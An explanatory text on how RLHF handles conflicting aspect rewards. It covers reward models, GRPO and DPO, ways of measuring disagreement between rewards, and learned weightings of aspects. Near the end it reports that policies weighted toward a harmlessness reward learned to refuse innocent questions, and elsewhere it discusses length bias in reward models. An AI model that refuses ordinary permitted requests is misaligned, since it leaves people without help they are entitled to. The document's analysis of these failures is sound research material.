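# Handling conflicting aspect rewards in reinforcement learning from feedback

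## Overall scores, aspect scores and how they come to disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. A second model, the reward model, scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may measure the answer's overall quality (a holistic reward) or a single quality such as factuality, safety or length (an aspect reward). Developers increasingly use several rewards at once. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists helpfulness, safety, conciseness, instruction following and tool use among the qualities that training now has to address together.

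Two rewards conflict when they give the higher score to different answers in the same pair. Such conflicts are common. UltraFeedback is a widely used public dataset with preferences for separate aspects of each answer, and *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found explicit conflict in nearly 30% of its samples. Some researchers discard whatever conflicts, while others keep everything and look for a compromise. A common argument for discarding is that it makes training more stable. But it also changes the objective the policy learns, and training could be more stable just because the new objective is easier.

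### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because it is often easier to get people to pick the better of two answers than to get experts to write good ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of answers.

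The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one answer beating another is its share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, which gives, for a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

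If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a labeller is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer is about 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, so the loss is largest for pairs where the rejected answer scores far above the chosen one.

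The formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The gaps measure how predictable the labellers' choices were, which is perhaps not what one would want when adding rewards together. A quality that people find easy to judge will tend to produce wide gaps and so dominate a sum, whether or not anyone thinks it is the more important one.

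### From a score to a policy

Training then raises the policy's average reward while keeping the policy close to the original model. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the original model. The divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Three algorithms are common in the literature.

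*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO uses an advantage $A$ for each action, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value model, predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A\big)$, where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes the gain from moving $\rho$ away from 1 by more than $\epsilon$, which is typically 0.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

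Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt, and each rollout's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If four rollouts have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change these advantages.

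Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also drops the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the policy defines a reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an ordinary classification problem on a fixed set of pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, more strongly when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. A method that discards some of the training data would therefore naturally discard pairs with DPO, while with PPO and GRPO, which train on fresh rollouts, it can discard rollouts.

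### Splitting the judgement

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the starting point for aspect rewards in this literature. It argues that a single overall score carries little information when the answer is long. An answer may have a false third sentence and an irrelevant fifth one, and leave out half of what the reader needed. A labeller comparing it with an answer that has a different mix of faults will be unsure which is better, and the resulting score doesn't show which fault the policy should fix.

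They built a dataset called QA-Feedback out of ASQA, an existing collection of ambiguous factual questions. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages, and the policy must write a paragraph-length answer from them. There are 3,853 training questions, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The policy, a T5-large model, first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered the remaining training and development questions, and paid workers marked the faults in what it wrote. From those marks came three reward models:

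- Relevance gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence, depending on whether it predicts irrelevance, repetition or incoherence there. Its accuracy was 69.6%.
- Factuality gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, depending on whether it predicts a claim that is wrong or that the passages do not support. Its accuracy was 77.8%.
- Completeness gives one score to the whole answer, and learned from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly.

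The same workers also gave overall preferences, and a holistic reward model trained on 14,981 of those pairs ordered only 57.2% of pairs correctly, little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that overall judgements are more ambiguous than focused ones. This is some evidence, but the two tests differ because a program derived the completeness model's training pairs from the workers' corrections. Labels made by a consistent rule are presumably easier to predict than people's raw choices.

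Training on all three rewards gave better answers in some respects than training on the holistic reward. Human judges found the answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. The difference in overall quality was less clear. The judges preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5% of comparisons and the holistic one in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. If those figures come from the same 200 test questions as the other human ratings, the fine-grained policy won 61 comparisons and lost 49, a difference that chance could easily produce.

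### Three reasons why rewards disagree

Sometimes the qualities themselves conflict. In QA-Feedback, relevance conflicts with completeness because each extra piece of background makes an answer more complete but may make it less relevant. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. As the weight fell from 0.4 to 0.2, average answer length grew by nearly half, the share of sub-sentences not flagged by the relevance model fell from 64% to 43%, and the factuality and completeness scores both rose. When they removed the relevance reward altogether, average length rose from 102 to 179, completeness rose sharply, and the policy began copying large parts of the passages. Better reward models would not have removed this conflict, because someone still has to decide how much background a reader wants.

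An overall label can also conceal a trade-off between aspects. When a user asks for something harmful, labellers have to choose between a helpful answer and a harmless one. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The holistic reward therefore already favoured helpfulness in such conflicts, although the developers chose the opposite priority for evaluating the model.

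The second reason the scores disagree is noise. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so any reward model trained on such labels picks up a good deal of noise. Aspect rewards are noisy too. Wu's team examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them involved background information, which is hard to classify as helpful or off-topic. Noise alone can cause a lot of conflict. Suppose two rewards predict the same preference, one with 57.2% accuracy and the other with 70.9%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on $0.572 \times 0.291 + 0.428 \times 0.709$, or 47%, of all pairs, even though the example involves no trade-off. The less accurate reward, which could well be the holistic one, causes more of the disagreement.

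Lastly, the holistic reward may have a systematic bias that an aspect reward reveals. The best-known example is length bias, where reward models tend to score longer answers higher whether or not they are better. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One answer gives it in a sentence, and another gives it, repeats it in other words and adds that temperature is an important concept in physics. A holistic reward with a length bias scores the second answer higher, and a conciseness reward scores the first higher. Discarding the conciseness reward because of this conflict would remove the only part of the system that was correcting the error. Aspect rewards can have the same bias, however. Zhang and colleagues had to counter it in their own aspect models, partly by training on a better balance of long and short preferred answers and partly by adding an explicit length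 term to the loss.

All three look the same in the data: one reward is higher for A and the other is higher for B. Zhang and colleagues include in their definition of a conflict the claim that it comes mainly from poor data quality and not from real trade-offs. That may be roughly right for their data, but it is an assumption, and much of the justification for a method that filters conflicts out depends on it.

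### What a weighted sum hides

The simplest way to train on several rewards is to add them up with fixed weights, $r = \sum_k w_k r_k$, and treat the total as a single reward. Wu's team did this with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Rewards with equal weights can still differ in influence. Their relevance reward is given once per sub-sentence and their completeness reward once per answer, so in a plain total an answer with ten clean sub-sentences earns ten times 0.3 for relevance.

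A weighted sum also conceals disagreement. Here are two invented answers to the same question, with two rewards and three choices of weights (factuality first):

| | Factuality | Completeness | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.6 / 0.4 | Sum at 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| B: full, with a false claim | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

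With equal weights, A and B have the same total. If they made up the whole group, GRPO would compute an advantage of zero for both, so they would provide no training signal, even though their scores differ sharply on each separate reward. A small change in the weights would put either A or B ahead, depending on its direction. A third answer with a middling 0.6 on both aspects would also get the same total at equal weights, so the total wouldn't show that it was a different kind of answer.

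With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A's overall score is only 0.10 higher than B's. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.05, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. The advantages, and therefore the update, would be the same if both rewards favoured A.

Normalising each reward separately before adding them avoids this. A then gets +1 from factuality and −1 from completeness, which leaves +0.2 at the same weights. Liu and colleagues object that the opposed signals now mostly cancel, which they consider a waste of learning signal. One could equally say that the small total correctly reflects a weak case for A. Much of the disagreement over discarding conflicts is about which of these readings is right.

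### What there is to discard

The coarsest option is to drop an aspect for every prompt throughout training. *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this to aspects with a high inconsistency rate, the share of answer pairs that the aspect reward and the holistic reward rank in opposite order. Where a judge model scores answers against a rubric (a list of written criteria), one can remove a single criterion and keep the rest. One can also keep all the rewards and remove training pairs instead. Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how well the aspects agree about them and train on the top portion, in some experiments only 30% of the data. The most fine-grained option is to remove individual rollouts. Liu and colleagues mask an answer during training if its advantages on different rewards have opposite signs.

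If a developer drops the safety reward, training encourages safety only as far as the holistic reward happens to reflect it. If the developer instead drops only the rollouts on which safety and helpfulness conflict, both rewards still count, but the policy learns about them only from the easy cases, where they don't conflict.

### What "stable training" can mean

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure". Instability can refer to at least four things, and a method may fix one without affecting the others.

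It can mean that results depend on luck. Every run begins from a random starting point, its seed, and if five seeds give five quite different policies, we can learn little from a single good result. Researchers can repeat the run and report the spread, but training language models is expensive, so three repetitions are common. Wu and colleagues used three, which is enough to detect large variation but not to measure moderate variation well.

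It can also refer to the reward curves within a single run. When there are several rewards, how steadily one curve rises can be a misleading sign of how well training is going. In the QA-Feedback experiments, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, which viewed alone would have suggested that the run was going wrong. Completeness fell first and then rose, before all three rewards settled at a balance.

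Collapse is more serious. The policy may start giving one high-scoring answer where it used to give many, or its text may degenerate altogether. The KL penalty exists partly to prevent this. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a simplified DPO, without the extra weight on wrongly ordered pairs, could make the model degenerate, so this can happen even without conflicting rewards or reinforcement learning.

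The last meaning is insensitivity, which requires that a slightly different reward produce only a slightly different policy. The fine-grained policy of Wu's team was rather sensitive by this standard, since raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average length of its answers by about a quarter. They present this as an advantage because it lets a developer tune the model for different users. That holds when the developer chooses the change in weight, but the same sensitivity is a nuisance when the reward changes because a noisy reward model was retrained on a new batch of labels.

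## Measuring agreement between rewards from pairs of answers

A developer who wants to discard the aspects that conflict with a holistic reward must first count the conflicts. The usual method is to collect many pairs of answers, score every answer with both the aspect reward and the holistic reward, and calculate the percentage of pairs that the two rewards rank in opposite order. This percentage is easy to compute, but noise, real trade-offs and biases in the holistic reward can all raise it.

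### The inconsistency rate

Suppose there are $n$ prompts with two answers to each, $y_i$ and $y_i'$. Let $\Delta h_i$ be the holistic score of $y_i$ minus that of $y_i'$, and let $\Delta a_i$ be the same difference in the aspect score. The inconsistency rate is

$$I = \frac{\#\{i : \Delta h_i \,\Delta a_i < 0\}}{\#\{i : \Delta h_i \neq 0\}}.$$

The product in the numerator is negative exactly when the two rewards rank the answers in opposite orders. The rate is 0% for an aspect that always ranks answers in the same order as the holistic reward, about 50% for an unrelated aspect, and 100% for an aspect that always ranks them in the opposite order.

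The denominator follows Lai and colleagues, who drop pairs with equal holistic scores. They give no rule for ties in the aspect score, so their definition, taken literally, keeps those pairs in the denominator but never counts them as disagreements. This makes coarse aspects look more consistent than they are. An aspect that ties on 40% of pairs and agrees with the holistic score on half of the rest would have a disagreement rate of 30%. This could easily matter when the aspect score is the share of correct sentences, because two short answers will often both be free of errors. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, drop ties on either side. That removes the problem, but the rate then describes only the pairs where neither score is tied.

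The rate also ignores the size of the gaps, so a pair of answers whose scores on an aspect barely differ counts as much as a pair whose scores are far apart. For example, two answers to a cooking question may hardly differ in harmlessness, but the tiny difference still has a sign, and half the time that sign will be the opposite of the other aspect's.

Without ties, the inconsistency rate is a rank correlation in another form. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently, so

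$$\tau = (1 - I) - I = 1 - 2I.$$

A rate of 30% therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.4. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation $\rho$ also converts if the two scores are jointly normal:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad I = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}.$$

For each pair of answers, each reward gives a gap between the two scores. Once rescaled to the same spread, the two gaps can be treated as projections of one arrow onto two lines that meet at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = \rho$, the correlation between the gaps. If the scores are normally distributed, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so the gaps have opposite signs, and the rewards conflict, for a share $\theta/\pi$ of pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, the rewards conflict on 33% of pairs. Even at 0.9, which most people would take to mean that the two rewards are nearly the same, they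 conflict on 14%, or about one pair in seven.

This formula correlates the gaps between each reward's scores for two answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, the scores themselves will correlate if both rewards score answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones, even if the rewards never agree about which of two answers to the same question is better.

### How much disagreement comes from noise

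Even two rewards for the same quality will disagree often if their errors are independent. When one is right on 70% of pairs and the other on 71%, exactly one of them is wrong on

$$0.70 \times 0.29 + 0.30 \times 0.71 = 0.416,$$

or about 42% of pairs. Accuracies near 70% are realistic, since the completeness model that Wu's team trained ordered pairs about that well.

The expected rate of disagreement depends a good deal on the assumption that the two rewards make mistakes independently. They would disagree on only 1% of pairs if they made almost all their mistakes on the same pairs, and on 59% if they never made a mistake on the same pair. Real reward models probably share some mistakes, since many of them learn from similar data and favour long answers.

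Noise also hides real trade-offs. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which the two qualities really do favour different answers, and let $p$ and $q$ be the accuracies of the two rewards. If the errors are independent of each other and of the trade-off, then

$$1 - 2I = (1 - 2d)(2p - 1)(2q - 1).$$

When the two reward models are 70% and 71% accurate, a trade-off on 30% of pairs raises the measured disagreement rate only from 41.6% to 46.6%. An aspect with no trade-off would give the same 46.6% if its reward model were 58.5% accurate. A developer could not tell from this rate alone whether the aspect conflicted with overall quality or its reward model was inaccurate.

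A larger sample would make the rate more precise but wouldn't show how much of it is noise. The standard error of the rate is $\sqrt{I(1-I)/n}$. For a rate of 42% and about 3,850 pairs, roughly one for each training prompt in QA-Feedback, this is 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 40.4% to 43.6%. A five-point difference between two aspects is therefore very unlikely to be due to sampling error. With 400 pairs the standard error would be 2.5 points, and such a difference would be much less certain. The formula assumes independent pairs, and ten pairs from one prompt provide less information than ten pairs from ten prompts.

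### Which answers go into the pairs

The inconsistency rate depends on the set of answers as well as the two rewards. Lai and colleagues generated both answers in each pair from the same initial model, one by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, and the other by sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The two answers therefore differ systematically, and this alone can make the rewards agree. Suppose two otherwise unrelated rewards each favour the greedy answer on 80% of pairs. They agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 68%, of pairs, which gives an inconsistency rate of 32%. On pairs of sampled answers, the same two rewards would disagree half the time. Pairs of sampled answers are also closer to the groups of rollouts that GRPO compares.

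For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating across all aspects and paired it with a randomly chosen alternative. They then labelled the pair according to one aspect, picked at random. An answer with the best average will usually win on most aspects, so these pairs should conflict less often than two answers picked at random. They also varied the conflict level by changing how often each aspect supplied the label, making three versions of the same UltraFeedback data with conflict levels of 10%, 20% and 30%.

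The rate of disagreement may also change as the policy learns. An untrained policy sometimes writes garbled answers, which nearly every reward penalises, so the rewards agree. Once the policy stops writing them, the rewards may conflict on most of the remaining differences between its answers. The rate would then rise during training, although neither reward had changed.

There is some evidence that the rate changes with the model, although not necessarily upwards. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained image generators in several ways and measured how often the same reward models agreed about pairs of the resulting images. The reward models agreed more often on images from the paper's own method, in which the model is told during training which image won on each aspect, than on images from standard DPO. A rate measured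 only on the initial policy may therefore be out of date by the end of training. Methods such as GD²PO avoid this problem by looking for conflicts among fresh rollouts.

### Levels of conflict in existing data

Published conflict rates range from under 3% to 82%, and much of the spread comes from different definitions of conflict. Zhang and colleagues count a conflict when the preference on a single aspect opposes the overall preference, and they report conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. Tsoi and Dönmez compared UltraFeedback's aspects with one another, dropping ties, and found that helpfulness conflicted with honesty on 18.1% of pairs, with truthfulness on 19.2% and with instruction following on 16.4%.

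*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for HelpSteer2, a preference dataset with human ratings. In 60% of its pairs, the winning answer did not score strictly higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This test is stricter because the winner must beat the other answer on every reward, and a tie counts as a failure. If the label and the two rewards were unrelated, 75% of pairs would fail, and with four unrelated rewards about 94% would. HelpSteer's ratings cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but not harmlessness, so the harmlessness scores presumably came from a model and added noise.

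Adding more rewards has the same effect in the image data of Jang and colleagues. They combined a human preference with four automatic scores, and only 18% of the image pairs were free of conflict. They grouped each automatic score into 100 bins and treated two images in the same bin as tied, so the smallest differences did not count. The human preference had a correlation of 0.26 with PickScore, a model's estimate of which image people would choose, and only 0.01 with a model's score for aesthetic quality. The three most similar automatic scores, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with one another. If the normal formula holds for them, any two of these three still conflict on 34% to 36% of image pairs.

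Jang and colleagues take the near-zero correlations as evidence that the rewards contradict each other, which seems too strong. Two unrelated rewards disagree on half of all pairs, but a quarter of answers will be above the median on both, so a policy can improve on both by producing more of those answers. Improving on one reward usually means getting worse on the other only when the two disagree on well over half of pairs.

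Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found both situations in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They scored answers from a model that had not yet been trained on any of the rewards and counted how often two reward models ordered a pair of answers the same way. Two of their datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, contain requests to an assistant, and the third, TL;DR, contains Reddit posts to summarise. The last column below shows the agreement rate that the normal formula predicts from their rank correlations $\rho_s$, after the standard conversion $\rho = 2\sin(\pi\rho_s/6)$.

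| Data | Rewards | Agreement | Rank correlation | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 | 26.6% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 | 26.4% |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 | 35.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 | 38.1% |
| TL;DR | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 | 43.6% |
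| TL;DR | Summary quality (second model), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 | 43.8% |

The prediction is never off by more than 0.6 points, so for these rewards the correlation and the agreement rate give the same information. In dialogue the rewards conflict on 62% to 74% of pairs, so they do oppose each other, partly because the humour reward favours brief, casual replies while the helpfulness reward favours detail. In summarisation the rewards conflict on about 56% of pairs, which is close to chance, so Lee and colleagues describe these objectives as barely conflicting. The training results supported this. Their method trains one policy to follow whatever weights the prompt states, and with the second summary model it gave nearly identical summaries at every setting. Even separate policies trained for each setting differed only slightly.

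The dialogue figures may overstate how often the rewards conflict over answers to the same request. Lee and colleagues do not say whether both answers in a pair come from the same prompt. If the pairs mix prompts, a refusal of a dangerous request could be compared with a full answer to an innocent one, and some of the disagreement would come from differences between the prompts.

### Predicting conflict before training

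Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether measurements that take little compute can predict which objectives a model can improve on together. They used MODPO, a version of DPO that takes its preference pairs from one objective and adjusts the loss by the reward gap on a second. The first objective was always helpfulness. Before training, they measured the conflict rate in the dataset's ratings. They also had the starting model answer each prompt in a set once, scored the answers on both objectives with the reward model ArmoRM, and computed the correlation between the two scores. They then trained models with several weightings of the two objectives and checked on 400 prompts whether both scores had risen.

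| Dataset | Second objective | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 2.7% | 0.981 | All |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 6.7% | 0.911 | All |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% | 0.095 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | Longer answers | 22.6% | −0.162 | One |
| HelpSteer | Shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.162 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 18.1% | 0.854 | None |
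| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 16.4% | 0.879 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.810 | None |

The measurements worked fairly well on HelpSteer, whose ratings come from people. Both scores rose at every weight where conflict was rare, and they never rose together where it was very common. The two rows for length use the same ratings with opposite signs, so a rate of 22.6% in one becomes 77.4% in the other. A developer who includes length among the candidate aspects therefore has to decide first whether to reward longer or shorter answers, because a rate far above 50% might only mean that the sign is wrong.

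On UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, low conflict and high correlations predicted that the objectives would improve together, but the second score fell at every weight. The trained models wrote very long and repetitive answers, averaging about 970 words in some cases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition, both UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 and the results came much closer to the prediction. The HelpSteer scores hardly moved. So at least part of the apparent conflict came from the way the models generated text. However, the same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the experiment can't show whether the answers improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores. Each result also comes from a single seed.

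The correlation also has a weakness as a predictor because it uses only one answer per prompt. It therefore compares answers to different questions, and may be high because both scores fall on hard prompts. Using one reward model to score both objectives could raise it further. For HelpSteer's complexity ratings, the normal formula would give a conflict rate of 47% from the correlation of 0.095, more than twice the measured 20.2%. The two measurements use different answers and different scorers, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

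### Why a low rate can be a bad sign

Lai and colleagues select the aspects with the lowest inconsistency rates because they want a "copilot" for the holistic reward. In the extreme case, this rule favors a useless aspect. An aspect reward that copies the holistic reward has an inconsistency rate of 0, so it would be selected first, but adding it to the holistic reward only multiplies every score by a constant, which doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

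In HelpSteer, correctness is nearly such a copy of helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that one model can serve both objectives, and that letting users set a weight between them would give them a false choice. By the same reasoning, a developer who already had the helpfulness reward would probably lose little by dropping correctness, even though correctness is the aspect that a consistency rule would keep.

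The opposite mistake is to discard an aspect reward that corrects the holistic reward, like the conciseness reward in the boiling-point example. If a holistic reward is right on 80% of pairs and all its errors come from length bias, an aspect reward that is always right disagrees with it on 20% of pairs. An aspect reward with exactly the same bias never disagrees with it. A selection rule based on the disagreement rate would keep the biased aspect reward and might discard the accurate one.

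Some agreement is still desirable, because two rewards that track the same quality and err independently can correct each other's noise. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 71%, the rewards are right on 85% of the pairs on which they agree, but they disagree on 42% of all pairs. Even a perfect aspect reward would disagree with a holistic reward of 70% accuracy on 30% of pairs, because the holistic reward gets those pairs wrong. If an aspect reward disagrees with it on only 10% of pairs, the aspect reward must share at least two thirds of the holistic reward's mistakes. A lower disagreement rate is therefore a good sign only down to the holistic reward's error rate, below which the two rewards must share mistakes.

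### Telling errors from trade-offs

Human labels on the conflicting pairs would separate most of these cases. Labellers who cannot see the scores would say which answer is better overall and, separately, which is better on the aspect. If they agree with the aspect reward on both questions, the holistic reward is wrong, and if they agree with the holistic reward on both, the aspect reward is wrong. If they prefer one answer overall and the other on the aspect, the trade-off is real. A random sample of 200 conflicting pairs would estimate the share of each case to within about seven percentage points, enough for a rough diagnosis. Each pair would need several labellers, because InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with one another.

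Labels like these can also directly test whether an aspect reward is redundant. The test fits a Bradley-Terry model that predicts the overall human choice from both gaps, $\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta h + \beta\,\Delta a)$, and checks whether it predicts new pairs better than a model with the holistic gap alone. The improvement would be large if the aspect reward captures something important that the holistic reward misses, and zero if it is only a copy. The labels must be independent of the holistic reward. If GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the data that trained the holistic reward, the test could miss any bias that GPT-4 has.

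Rescoring answers with a second reward model is cheaper than having people judge them, and it sometimes reveals errors in the reward used for training. Lee and colleagues rescored their trained policies' answers with reward models not used in training. On HH-RLHF, policies that put most of the weight on harmlessness had learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward used in training gave these refusals high scores, and the new one gave them low scores. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the requests were harmful and refusing was right. Before training, however, harmlessness and helpfulness had agreed on nearly the same share of pairs in both datasets (26.0% in HH-RLHF and 26.1% in BeaverTails), so the agreement rate could not have been used to predict that the reward would prove faulty on only one of them.

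## Reward models that give both aspect scores and an overall score

A single reward model can score several aspects, combine them into an overall score, and learn from people's overall preferences how much each aspect should count. The developer then doesn't have to decide before training whether to keep a conflicting aspect. Depending on how the model combines the scores, that aspect may get a small or negative weight, or count only on some prompts. ALARM uses separate reward models instead.

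### One pair under three sets of weights

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest in a shed. Answer A explains at length how to remove it but doesn't mention protective clothing. Answer B briefly advises calling a pest controller. A scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.4 for safety and 0.4 for conciseness, and B scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. These scores and the weights below are invented.

| Weights | Helpfulness | Safety | Conciseness | Total for A | Total for B |
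|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand, all equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Learned once for all prompts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Learned for this kind of prompt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The first row uses the ordinary weighted sum, and B wins narrowly. In the second, the weights are learned once for all prompts, so they reflect the average prompt in the preference data. Few of those prompts involve any danger, so safety seldom predicts which answer people choose. It therefore gets a modest weight, and A wins. In the third, the model can recognise a dangerous request and raise the weight on safety, so B wins again. The aspect scores, and so the conflict between safety and helpfulness, are the same in all three rows.

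### Weights learned from overall preferences

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built an early version of the second row. They asked a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and whether the answer has enough detail, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They rescaled each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then fitted a logistic regression to pairs of answers that people had compared:

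$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c \big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score that is a weighted sum of the features. The regression learns only the 14 weights $\lambda_c$, while the language model that rates the features stays as it is. Go and colleagues fitted the weights twice on HH-RLHF, once with ratings from GPT-3.5 and once with ratings from Flan-T5-XL, a much weaker model with 3 billion parameters. Some of the weights were:

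| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 ratings | Weight with Flan-T5 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

A higher rating is better for every feature in the table, so the negative weight means that the second model penalises readable answers when the other features are equal. People presumably don't dislike readable answers, since readability gets a clearly positive weight on the same kind of data with the other rater. Most of the features are positively correlated, and a regression weight measures what a feature adds when the other features are already in the model. For example, if Flan-T5 gives very short answers high readability ratings, a negative weight could improve the predictions by correcting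 for that.

A negative weight on a feature such as readability can improve predictions but still make a bad training reward, because it rewards the policy for writing less readable text. If the feature were dropped, only the other features would influence readability. Go and colleagues used best-of-n sampling instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. They generated many answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the readability of the chosen answers rose less than their level of detail. Readability could still rise despite its negative weight because readable answers also tend to be good in other ways.

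Having so few weights made the reward model less sensitive to its training data. Go and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, used one to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and scored the chosen answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed much more closely than those of two conventional reward models. The scores were already consistent with only 500 training pairs. This stability comes from fixing the features in advance, which also prevents the model from learning any quality missing from the list.

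When the compositional model with Flan-T5 ratings chose the best of 16 answers, Claude 2 also preferred its choice to a random answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a conventional reward model of the same size. With only the single question about helpfulness, the same Flan-T5 reached 70.7%, so about 12 points of the 15-point gain don't require separate aspects. They may come from asking a capable model for a rating instead of training a new model on limited data.

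### Weights that depend on the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets new weights on its aspect scores for each prompt. It builds on Llama-3 8B, which turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of features. A linear layer predicts 19 ratings from this vector, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code readability. The training ratings come from eight datasets and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each dataset trains only the outputs for the qualities it rates.

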